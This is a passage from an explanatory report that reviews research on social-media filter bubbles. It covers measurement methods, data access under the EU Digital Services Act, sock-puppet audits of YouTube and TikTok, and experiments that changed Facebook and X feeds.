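None of these measures can show whether a feed is narrow because of the algorithm or because of the user's choices. Feng and colleagues introduced "bubble escape potential" to separate the two. They reasoned that a filter bubble is more severe if a user who tries to leave it still doesn't see varied content.

To calculate it, they simulate the same users twice. In one run, the users deliberately choose some items outside their tastes, and in the other they rely on the recommendations and their existing tastes. The system retrains after each round, and the researchers count the categories in every list it recommends. For each round,

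escape potential = total categories shown to exploring users / total categories shown to passive users

They then average this over all rounds. A lower score is supposed to indicate a more severe bubble, because exploring makes less difference.

Researchers tested the measure on film ratings and book reviews, using a language model to simulate 200 users for eight rounds. More accurate recommenders tended to have lower scores. On the film data, random recommendations scored 1.35, while TiCoSeRec, an accurate system that relies on the order of a user's past choices, scored 1.24. In one comparison, making the users more exploratory affected variety more than switching algorithms did. This supports taking users' behaviour into account, at least among simulated users. The simulated users matched the real users' preferences about 68% of the time.

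The scores are hard to interpret. Random recommendations don't respond to anything the user does, so exploring should make no difference and the ratio should be about 1. The exploring users were also set to the highest level of activity, and may have scored higher because they looked through more pages. If so, part of every score reflects how much users browse.

The ratio can also get worse when everyone's feed becomes more varied. If exploring users see 10 categories and passive users see 8, the ratio is 1.25. Adding two categories to both lowers it to 1.2. This may explain why replacing 30% of recommendations with random items slightly reduced the escape potential in the study. Feng and colleagues concluded that mild randomness does not relieve filter bubbles, but the ratio could have fallen even if both groups saw more categories than before.

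Their measure is better for assessing how a system responds to exploration than how varied its recommendations are. If a system doubled the number of categories for everyone, its score would stay the same, which Feng and colleagues regard as an advantage. The calculation also uses only the number of categories, not each one's share of the feed, so it would treat the two 20-post feeds as equally varied.

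### Where exposure data come from

Records of what users saw come from five main sources.

| Source | Who can get it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Platform logs | The platform, its chosen partners and, in principle, vetted researchers under EU law | Activity on other platforms, and whether the user paid attention |
| Browser extensions | Researchers who can persuade people to install one | Use of phone apps, and posts the platform did not send |
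| Donated data | Researchers who can persuade people to request and share their records | Anything missing from the platform's export, often including unclicked posts |
| Automated test accounts | Anyone with the technical skill, though platforms may block them | Real people's behaviour, history and friends |
| Users' recall | Anyone who can run a survey | Most of the posts people scrolled past |

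Platform logs are potentially the most complete source, since they cover phones as well as computers and can include the inventory and the predicted scores. But outsiders depend on the platform or the law for access, and even public data has become harder to get. Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that X withdrew its free research access in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024.

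Browser extensions can record a feed without the platform's help. In *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) describe one they used on X with 1,256 people over ten days. It intercepts posts before they reach the screen and can also log likes, shares and time spent. X sends about 35 posts at a time, but a user may close the page after reading five. Counting all 35 would then overstate what the user saw, so the extension also has to track how far they scrolled.

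Mobile use is the bigger gap. Phone apps have security features that stop outsiders from reading their network traffic, and app stores don't allow modified versions of the major apps. Piccardi and colleagues suggest estimating what is missing by comparing the number of likes the extension recorded with the participant's total. If it recorded 30 out of 100, most of her activity probably took place elsewhere. Her phone feed may also differ from her desktop feed, in which case more desktop data would not fill the gap.

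Data donation can cover phone use. European privacy law entitles people to a copy of their personal data, which they can pass on to researchers. TikTok's export includes a history of the videos a user has watched, and the earlier estimate of how often TikTok exploits new users' known interests relied on donated records. Donation works well for an app that shows one video at a time, but less well for a feed of short posts if the export lists only those the user liked or answered. People who donate their viewing history may also differ from those who refuse.

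Automated test accounts give researchers the most control. Researchers can create two identical accounts, have one watch football videos to the end and the other skip them, and record every post each account receives. But a script that never varies its behaviour may push a feed further in one direction than a person would, and a new account lacks the years of activity that shape a real user's feed.

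### Access under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to request data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These include Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube and TikTok. Peers notes that the European Commission added Reddit in August 2026.

The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe two routes to platform data. Article 40(12) gives independent researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, access to data that is already public on the platform. Article 40(4) covers non-public data and is open only to "vetted" researchers affiliated with a research institution. Public posts can help reconstruct a chronological feed, but what each person was shown is not public, so a study of exposure generally needs vetted access. VBB's *Delegated Act on Data Access under the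 DSA* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists content exposure and engagement history among the data vetted researchers can request.

Vetted access became available in late October 2025. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, keep the data secure, publish their results free of charge and show that they need the data to study a systemic risk in the EU, such as harm to elections or freedom of information. A study of political exposure fits these criteria more easily than a study of whether someone's feed is dominated by a hobby such as gardening. The regulator in the country where the platform is based makes the decision, normally within 80 working days. That country is often Ireland, whose regulator was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services in September 2025, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

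The route has produced very little data. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that they had approved none by mid-September, citing a conference talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute.

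In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their request for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and were rejected almost four months later. Their application failed on five of seven counts. It did not prove that they were eligible researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the authority making the decision. They advise treating an application as a legal procedure that needs the university's lawyers, data protection officers and security staff from the start.

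Researchers also have to specify data they have never seen. Platforms are supposed to publish catalogues of what they hold, but Bruns describes these as underdeveloped and superficial. Anyone comparing several platforms needs a separate application for each. In October 2025, the Commission also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were failing to provide adequate access to public data.

### How accurate users' own reports are

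Asking users is the cheapest way to collect data on exposure and the least accurate. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies Between Logged and Self-Reported Digital Media Use* (2021), Parry, Davidson and colleagues combined studies that compared people's estimates of their use with device or platform records. The average correlation was about 0.38, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. People's answers therefore accounted for only about 14% of the variation in their recorded use.

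Even a perfect correlation would not make the answers accurate, because everyone could double their true figure and the correlation would still be perfect. People do exaggerate how much news they watch. In *The Immensely Inflated News Audience* (2009), the political scientist Markus Prior found that Americans' survey answers implied an audience for network television news about three times as large as the ratings company Nielsen estimated.

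Errors of this size can hide real effects. Suppose the true correlation between time on a platform and hostility towards the other party is 0.20. If self-reported use correlates at 0.38 with actual use and the errors are random, researchers would find a correlation of only about 0.08 and would need roughly seven times as many participants to detect it. If hostile people overestimate their use more than others do, researchers could find a correlation where none exists.

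These studies mostly concern how long or how often people use media, which is easier to judge than what a feed contained. To report her cross-cutting share, a user would have to notice hundreds of posts, identify the side each came from and remember the proportions. She may well remember infuriating posts from the other side better than unremarkable ones from her own, and so overestimate how much opposing content she sees.

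## Separating the algorithm's effect from the user's choices

If a user's feed contains little from the other political side, the cause could be the ranking, the accounts she follows, or past clicks that the ranking has learned from. Researchers usually separate these by measuring the share of posts from the other side at each step, from the posts available to show her to the ones she clicks, and seeing where that share drops.

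### A comparison in steps

Suppose a platform has 1,000 political posts available for a user, shows her 200 of them and records 20 clicks.

| Step | Political posts | Cross-cutting posts | Cross-cutting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Shown | 200 | 54 | 27% |
| Clicked | 20 | 4 | 20% |

Ranking cuts the cross-cutting share by a tenth, and the user's clicking cuts what remains by about a quarter. Ranking accounts for three of the ten percentage points lost and clicking for seven.

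Some studies report relative chances instead. This user saw 18% of the available cross-cutting posts (54 of 300) and 20.9% of the others (146 of 700), so a cross-cutting post was 14% less likely than another post to reach her. The same ranking can also be described as a drop of three percentage points in the cross-cutting share, from 30% to 27%, or as a 10% relative drop in that share, so anyone comparing two studies has to check which kind of figure each one gives.

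The table also leaves out how her inventory formed. If 45% of all political posts on the platform come from the other side, their share of her inventory was already a third lower before ranking began. That drop comes partly from her choice of accounts and partly from the accounts the platform suggested.

The ranking step reflects the user's past choices as well as the algorithm. If a user ignores conservative posts for a year and the platform stops showing them, their removal can't be attributed to only one of the two. The ranking step measures only how today's feed differs from a random selection of the same inventory. The clicking step also combines both influences, because people click more on posts near the top. If ranking puts cross-cutting posts lower down, it causes some of the drop in clicks.

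### Facebook in 2014

*Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015) provided the model for this design. All three researchers worked for Facebook, so they could see what users' friends had shared as well as what appeared on screen. From July 2014 to January 2015, they studied 10.1 million US users who gave a political affiliation on their profiles. Software picked out links to "hard" news, such as politics and world affairs, and the researchers kept the 226,000 links that at least 20 of these users had shared. Friends' posts gave users about 3.8 billion chances to see one of these links. The links appeared on screen 903 million times, and users clicked on them 59 million times.

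The researchers scored each story by the average affiliation of the people who shared it. A story therefore counted as conservative if mostly conservatives shared it, whatever its content.

| | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-cutting share if stories came from random users | 45% | 40% |
| Cross-cutting share of stories from friends | 24% | 35% |
| Reduction in relative chance of being shown | 8% | 5% |
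| Reduction in relative chance of being clicked | 6% | 17% |

The last two rows are relative chances, like the 14% in the invented example. They imply that ranking lowered the cross-cutting share from 24% to about 22.5% for liberals and from 35% to about 34% for conservatives. Friends made a much larger difference for liberals, almost halving the share they would have got from random users.

Later accounts of the study give different figures, possibly in part because *Science* attached a summary to the article that put the reductions at roughly 15% for ranking and 70% for clicking. Neither figure matches the results in the text.

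Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choices limited exposure to opposing views more than algorithms did. Facebook's announcement (2015) similarly described the feed as "slightly more aligned" with a user's own ideology and pointed to the friends people choose. But for liberals, ranking had a slightly larger effect than clicking. Users also click on a story only after seeing it, so clicking could have limited exposure only by influencing later rankings.

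The conclusion therefore depends heavily on treating friendships as individual choices. Solomon Messing, one of the three researchers, later conceded that this overlooked Facebook's friend suggestions and the ways its design shapes behaviour. Messing's *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* also notes that the study covered only news shared by individual users, not by pages or groups.

Critics also objected to the sample. The team's follow-up post, *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015), reports that the people studied made up 25% of active US adult users. About 31% of active men gave a political affiliation, compared with 22% of women, and the most frequent users were more likely to give one. In a preliminary analysis, people with weaker affiliations had more cross-cutting content at every step. The average user therefore probably saw more of it than the people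 in the study, but this doesn't show whether ranking affected the average user more or less.

### Facebook in 2020

González-Bailón and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, made a similar comparison with aggregated data on 208 million US users around the 2020 election. They used an isolation index to measure how separated liberal and conservative audiences were at each step. Separation was already high in the inventory, higher in what users were shown and highest in what they engaged with. A substantial part of the news reached almost only conservatives.

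David Lazer, who co-led the study, told the university news site Northeastern Global News (*Democrats and Republicans consume very different news content on Facebook, researcher says*) that much of the separation came from pages and groups rather than from sharing between individual users. The 2015 study could not have detected this.

Messing disputes that ranking increased the separation. The increase appears when the researchers group news by website, but not when they treat each link separately. Grouping by website hides separation on sites that host all kinds of material. If conservatives watch only conservative YouTube videos and liberals watch only liberal ones, YouTube as a whole appears to have a mixed audience.

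Measuring isolation by website could make ranking appear to separate audiences when it doesn't. Suppose half the links in everyone's inventory go to YouTube and half to partisan news sites, and no liberal ever sees the same link as a conservative. The isolation index is 1 when measured by link but only 0.5 when measured by website, because both groups see links to YouTube. If ranking then cuts YouTube to a fifth of the feed, perhaps because its videos load slowly, the website index rises to 0.8. The link index stays at 1 because the two groups had no links in common even before ranking.

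Messing co-authored the earlier study and used to work at Facebook, so has an interest in the matter, but González-Bailón and colleagues themselves warn that grouping by website understates separation. The link figures are therefore better evidence, and they show that ranking did not increase separation overall. It slightly increased separation for links shared by users and pages, but reduced it for links shared in groups.

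Neither version measures everything Facebook did. The inventory itself depends partly on Facebook's suggestions of friends, pages and groups, as González-Bailón and colleagues acknowledge.

### A feed at odds with its users' values

The Facebook studies classified news by the politics of the people who shared or saw it. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether a feed matches what its users care about.

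The researchers recruited 715 US users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension captured each person's personalised "For You" feed and their "Following" feed, which provided the pool of posts from accounts they followed. Participants completed a survey about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature. A language model trained on human judgements rated how strongly each post expressed these values.

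The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in For You. Rule-following, public safety and tradition raised a post's chances the most. Caring, dependability, protecting nature and concern for people in general lowered them.

The researchers used a rank correlation to compare the order in which the algorithm promoted a user's values with how much the user cared about each one. The correlation is −1 if the two orders are exactly reversed.

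| Match with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Values the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values users thought it promoted | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts that broadly matched their values, but the algorithm tended to promote the posts that matched them less. Across all users, the correlation between their values and what the algorithm promoted was −0.15 (95% confidence interval −0.17 to −0.13). Users viewed the algorithm more favourably than the data supported. In a second, preregistered study, where the researchers fixed the analysis in advance, the correlation was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The evidence for a mismatch is much stronger for Democrats, because the correlation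 for Republicans changed sign between the studies.

### The role of replies

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the mismatch. The posts people liked and reposted mostly fitted their values, but they also replied to some posts they objected to. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X's 2023 formula weighted them up to 27 times as heavily as likes. If a Democrat argues with a post about law and order, the system may show her more such posts, which she then argues with too.

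This explanation fits the results, but the evidence for it is limited. The engagement data covered 961 actions by 149 people, so 6.8% would be only about 65 replies. The researchers did not test the effect of changing the weight on replies, and they write that the mechanism still needs a causal test. But in their popular article, republished by Stuff, they call that weight a "smoking gun". Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that users engage more with content they disagree with, which is the opposite of what the study found for likes and reposts.

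The algorithm could also appear misaligned with a user's values without learning anything about that user. The posts that got the most engagement across X expressed values closer to those of Republicans. If X promoted popular posts about tradition to all its users equally, the algorithm would appear misaligned for anyone who ranks tradition low. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare people with the same values but different replying habits.

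X did not respond to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but its former head of product, Nikita Bier, replied in a post. He confirmed that the reply prediction had been the largest cause of "ragebait" (posts designed to provoke anger), but wrote that it no longer was. The previous month, X had multiplied the weight of a predicted reply by 15 when the post came from a friend, and Bier said this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The study's data are from 2024, so they can't confirm or refute his claim.

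### The reverse of a filter bubble

In Pariser's story about Facebook, the ranking removed conservatives he had chosen to hear from. If a filter bubble traps people among things they agree with, the ranking on X did the opposite. It favoured the posts that suited people least, even though they had chosen accounts that suited them.

These findings don't show that X's users see a balanced range of political views. The researchers measured values rather than parties, and a post stressing public safety can come from either side. They also measured only how ranking changed the mix of posts from followed accounts. Suppose 30% of the posts in a user's inventory express her favourite value and 10% express her least favourite. If ranking changes these to 27% and 12%, it shifts her feed away from her values, but she still sees more than twice as many posts expressing her favourite value as her least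 favourite.

A feed that matched her values perfectly could have the opposite problem. Epstein told 404 Media that people might end up in "value echo chambers", where everything they see fits what they already believe. So showing that a feed is misaligned with its users isn't enough to justify aligning it more closely. What users would choose if asked about the posts themselves also matters. Milli and colleagues asked users about posts in their audit of Twitter, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), which a later section covers.

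### Automated accounts

Researchers without access to a platform's inventory or to volunteers often use automated test accounts, also known as sock puppets. These studies are called audits.

Many of these studies examine YouTube. *Systematic review*, a survey of research on whether YouTube recommends problematic content, found that most studies ignored personalisation. Researchers typically started from a chosen video and followed recommendations at random, with no viewing history. This method shows which videos YouTube links to each other, but it can't detect a filter bubble.

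Other audits give each account a viewing history. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* used 360 new accounts in six political groups, from far left to far right. Real people may be less consistent than these accounts. But even a realistic history doesn't isolate the algorithm's effect. Suppose an account with a far-right history gets recommendations that are 40% far-right. If a real person with that history would otherwise watch 60% far-right videos, following the recommendations would make her viewing more moderate. If she would otherwise watch 20%, following them would make it more extreme.

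### Real viewers and their copies

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, added the missing comparison. They selected 125 viewing histories from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans. Of these, 32 were centrist and 93 included substantial far-right content. They chose so many far-right histories because such viewers are rare and seldom volunteer for studies.

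For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos in the real person's history. The other three followed recommendations. One watched the top sidebar video, another a random sidebar video and the third a random homepage video. The researchers repeated most of these runs, because identical accounts can get different recommendations.

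The accounts that followed recommendations ended up watching less partisan content than the real people did. The difference was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right content in the viewing history. Homepage recommendations were the most moderate. Similar experiments with far-left histories, and with accounts that subscribed to the far-right user's favourite channels, gave similar results.

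The team found that sidebar recommendations adapted within about 30 videos once an account switched to moderate content, whether it had watched 30 or 120 far-right videos beforehand. The homepage adapted more slowly, especially after the longer history, and still showed a few far-right videos 90 videos later.

This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube's recommendations at the time steadily led passive viewers to more extreme videos. It is weaker evidence about what people would watch if YouTube had no recommendations, because no account tested that. The real viewers had probably found some of their videos through recommendations, so their histories reflect the algorithm as well as their preferences. An account that picks at random from the sidebar also behaves differently from someone looking for far-right content, who may pick the one far-right video on an otherwise moderate list.

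The study also has practical limits. It excluded phones, compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and gave every video on a channel the same political score. YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2019 to reduce borderline content, so the results can't show whether earlier accusations were right.

### TikTok during the 2024 election

Comparing a feed with the accounts a user follows is harder on TikTok, because most of what it shows comes from recommendations. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) instead compared accounts trained on videos favouring opposite parties. The researchers completed 323 runs over 27 weeks, using phones set to appear to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Partisan accounts played up to 400 videos favouring one party over one day, then played whatever TikTok recommended for six days.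 Other accounts, used only in Georgia, had no political training.

Both kinds of partisan account got more content favouring their own side than the untrained accounts did, as personalisation would produce. But Republican-trained accounts got about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic-trained accounts got from theirs, and Democratic-trained accounts got about 7.5% more from the opposing side than Republican-trained accounts did. Most of the difference in opposing-side content came from videos attacking the account's own party, which made up 14.2% of recommendations in the comparison for Democratic-trained accounts and 5.8% for Republican-trained ones. Videos praising the other party made up 2.9% and 2.3%, respectively.

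A Democratic-trained account therefore had a higher share of cross-cutting content and a more hostile feed. Anyone measuring only the cross-cutting share would count this result in TikTok's favour.

The cause of the imbalance is uncertain. Ibrahim and colleagues found that likes, views, comments and follower counts could not explain it, but TikTok has other data that the researchers could not see. The training may also have differed between parties. Eight of the 12 Democratic source accounts belonged to officeholders, while the Republican ones more often belonged to independent creators, whose audiences may have different tastes. The researchers could classify only videos with English transcripts, about a quarter of all recommendations, and each account was only a week old when its run ended.

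Training the accounts is a weak point in audits generally. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) used 25 accounts. Researchers first had accounts passively watch partisan election videos, but this did not produce meaningful political personalisation, so they added active searching and checked the resulting feeds by hand. Without such a check, an audit may find no filter bubble only because its accounts gave the platform no preference to respond to.

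### Accounts coded male and female

In *Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 160 virtual accounts, half coded male and half female solely by what they watched. "Male" accounts watched cars, sport and gaming, while "female" accounts watched how-to, style and personal videos. News and politics made up a fifth of every account's viewing. After ten training videos, each account made 150 successive choices from YouTube's recommendations, following the same fixed proportions.

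Over the last 50 steps, politics made up 17.2% of recommendations to female-coded accounts and 13.4% of those to male-coded ones, a gap the researchers call relatively modest. The political topics differed more. Law and crime made up 17.8% of political videos for male-coded accounts and 9.4% for female-coded ones, while female-coded accounts saw more about international affairs and culture.

Whether male-coded or female-coded accounts had more variety depended on how the videos were categorised. Across YouTube's detailed categories, male-coded accounts had higher entropy than female-coded accounts (2.79 bits against 2.68). When the researchers used just three groups (the account's assigned interests, politics and everything else), male-coded accounts had lower entropy (1.32 bits against 1.40). The first result may be partly due to the design, which gave male-coded accounts three favourite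 categories and female-coded accounts two.

The study shows that non-political viewing can affect which political videos YouTube recommends. It doesn't show that YouTube treats men and women differently, since a woman who watches gaming videos would count as male here. To test that, researchers would need accounts with identical viewing but different stated genders. They would also need to vary the interests within each group, because the difference in crime videos might come from gaming alone.

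A large number of accounts can make such results look more general than they are. Eighty accounts running one script give a precise estimate of what YouTube recommends to that script, but they aren't a sample of 80 people. A small p-value means that random variation in the recommendations alone would rarely produce so large a difference, but it doesn't show that real viewers behave like the script.

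*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) replaces fixed scripts with language models. Each model gets a description of a person to imitate, including age, gender, race, education, a US city and one of nine political types defined by the Pew Research Center. This allows more varied behaviour, but the clicks are still a model's prediction of what such a person would do. Checking these predictions against real people's records would be more informative than adding accounts.

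### Effects on people

Even an audit with realistic accounts would measure only exposure. An automated account has no opinions to change, so it can't become more hostile to the other party or lose track of local politics. It also can't get bored, argue with a friend about a video, or hear the other side on television. Ibrahim and colleagues also surveyed 1,008 TikTok users, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report seeing more content from their own side. This is some evidence that people notice a difference like the one in the audit, but the sample was not representative, and the survey did not test whether the feed had changed anyone's views.

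A few videos might influence the views of someone who has just become interested in politics, even if a large shift in exposure may not change the views of someone whose opinions are settled. Measuring these effects requires experiments. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports experiments in which more partisan recommendations had no detectable short-term effect on attitudes.

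## Experiments that change people's feeds

Researchers have run randomised experiments on real platforms' feeds, with and without the platforms' cooperation, and on imitation platforms. Most found no effect on how people feel about the other political side. A few recent ones found small effects, and one found a shift in political opinions among people who started using an algorithmic feed, but not among people who stopped using one.

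### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Meta and outside academics ran the best-known experiments around the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the personalised feed to a chronological one for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, less uncivil language. But the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or in their affective polarization, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other.

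A second experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), kept the personalised feed but made it less one-sided. The researchers first measured how one-sided feeds were. In the summer of 2020, the median US user got 50.4% of the posts in their feed from friends, Pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7% from those on the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources. Most of this content was not political, and politics made up only 6.9% of the median user's feed.

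For three months, the researchers pushed down all content from like-minded sources in the feeds of some of their 23,377 participants. Such sources then made up 36.2% of what these participants saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Cross-cutting content increased only modestly, because sources that leaned neither way filled more of the space. These participants also became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw. The researchers found no measurable effect on eight measures of attitudes, including affective polarization and belief in false claims.

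The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each measure, but they could have missed much smaller ones. They also tested only a partial reduction in like-minded posts, among adults who may have used Facebook for years. If such posts had helped form these people's opinions much earlier, seeing fewer of them for three months might not have undone that influence.

### The dispute over emergency measures

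Facebook was not using its normal algorithm for much of this period. Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the feed to limit false claims of voter fraud (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*). Guess and colleagues did not report these changes, although they had warned that a different ranking system might give different results.

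The changes matter most for the finding that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the personalised feed than of the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues concluded that the emergency measures might explain a considerable part of this gap, which some readers took to mean that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation. Using separate data from Meta, they found that the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% after election day and stayed lower until March 2021.

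A rough calculation suggests that the measures don't explain the whole difference between the two feeds. If they caused the entire 24% drop and applied throughout the experiment, the normal algorithm would still have shown about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. The drop covered only 51 of the experiment's 91 days, which makes the correction smaller. But the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, and a surge in false claims after the election may have hidden part of the drop.

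The emergency measures' effect on the attitude results is harder to judge. The measures probably made the personalised feed better than usual. If the normal feed polarises people more than the emergency version did, the experiment understated the benefit of leaving it. Nyhan and colleagues' experiment ran on the same dates, but both of its groups had personalised feeds, so the measures presumably affected both.

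Meta could not block any of the results, and the lead academics had the final say over the analysis. These terms protect a study against suppression, but the platform can still change its algorithm partway through. Researchers who publish their analysis plan in advance may therefore still not know what the control group will see.

### A copy of YouTube

Both 2020 experiments removed something from people's usual feeds. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people in which researchers instead tried to create filter bubbles and rabbit holes.

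*Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version covering three experiments, describes the method. Participants answered questions about their views and, a week later, visited a site that looked like YouTube. It started them on a real video about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, they chose the next from four recommendations, which the researchers had taken from YouTube and rearranged. Some participants got mostly recommendations with the same slant as the video they had just watched, while others got an equal mix of both sides. After up to five videos, they answered the questions again.

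The slanted recommendations changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed, but had no detectable polarizing effect on their attitudes. Participants chose from the videos on offer, which is an advantage over experiments that make people watch a particular video, because partisan videos may affect people who would choose them differently from people who would avoid them.

The researchers argue that the burden of proof now lies with those who claim that algorithms polarise people. That seems fair for the claim that a few partisan recommendations can radicalise ordinary viewers. But people usually use "filter bubble" to mean something that develops over months. An effect too small to detect after five videos might add up over thousands, or might fade by the next day. The researchers acknowledge they can't rule out long-term effects or effects on small, vulnerable groups.

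### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let users choose between a personalised feed and a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help. They recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov, asked which feed each person already used, and paid everyone to spend about seven weeks on a feed chosen at random. Of the 4,965 people in the final sample, about three-quarters had started on the personalised feed, which was the default.

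The researchers compared people who switched feeds with people who kept the same feed, separately for those who started on the chronological feed and those who started on the personalised feed. The table gives the effects in standard deviations (SD).

| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
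| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| All policy and news opinions combined | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Only the first five effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the combined index runs from 0.04 to 0.21 SD. Among the people who switched the algorithm on, 25.2% thought the criminal investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

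The asymmetry between switching on and switching off is unlikely to be due to chance. If switching off simply reversed switching on, the two effects would add up to zero. On the combined index, they add up to 0.14 SD, with an interval of about 0.05 to 0.24 by a rough calculation from the published figures. This check is needed because one effect can be significant and the other insignificant even when the two don't really differ.

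Gauthier and colleagues attribute this finding to the accounts people follow. After seven weeks, 11.7% of those who had switched the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had not. As a result, their chronological feeds contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts. People who switched the algorithm off mostly kept following the same accounts. If the algorithm had introduced them to some of these accounts earlier, a chronological feed would still show those accounts' posts.

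This explanation is plausible but incomplete. It depends on a small number of people, since fewer than four extra people in every hundred followed a conservative account. Opinions may also persist without further exposure. Someone who has changed her mind about Ukraine, for example, might keep her new view without seeing more posts about it. The experiment can't separate these explanations because no participant switched the algorithm on and later off. A follow-up could test that, and could also remove the newly followed accounts from some people's feeds.

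The two groups also differed before the experiment began. The researchers randomised which feed people moved to, but people had chosen their own starting feed. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated, and used X more for news. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for such differences, but people who seek out a chronological feed may differ in ways the survey did not measure. Some had probably used the default feed before, so switching it on was not necessarily their first exposure.

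A filter bubble doesn't explain the shift in opinions well. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see on each feed. For Democrats, conservative posts made up 9.3% of political posts on the personalised feed and 5.4% on the chronological one, so personalisation increased the share from the opposing side. For Republicans and independents together, the conservative share was 54.2% on the personalised feed and 52.4% on the chronological one. The personalised feed also had a smaller share of posts from news organisations than the chronological feed (11.3% compared with 26.7%) and a larger share from political activists (27.3% compared with 21.5%). Any of these differences might have affected opinions. The shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

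### Changing the ranking itself

Researchers can also use a browser extension to test rankings that no platform offers. In a ten-day experiment on X, published in *Science* in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues used their extension, described earlier, to move posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes up or down in people's personalised feeds. Moving them down reduced affective polarisation by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale. Unlike the 2020 experiments, this one selected posts by the way the other side was discussed rather than by which side they came from.

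*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to Facebook, X and Reddit. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 US election and randomly assigned 9,386 desktop users to the platforms' normal ranking or one of five new ranking methods. Three of these methods came from a competition, and the researchers added the other two.

| Ranking method | What it did | Effect on affective polarization |
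|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, identity attacks and moral outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Recommended posts in which liberals or conservatives defied political stereotypes | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Not significant |
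| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news sources of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 SD |

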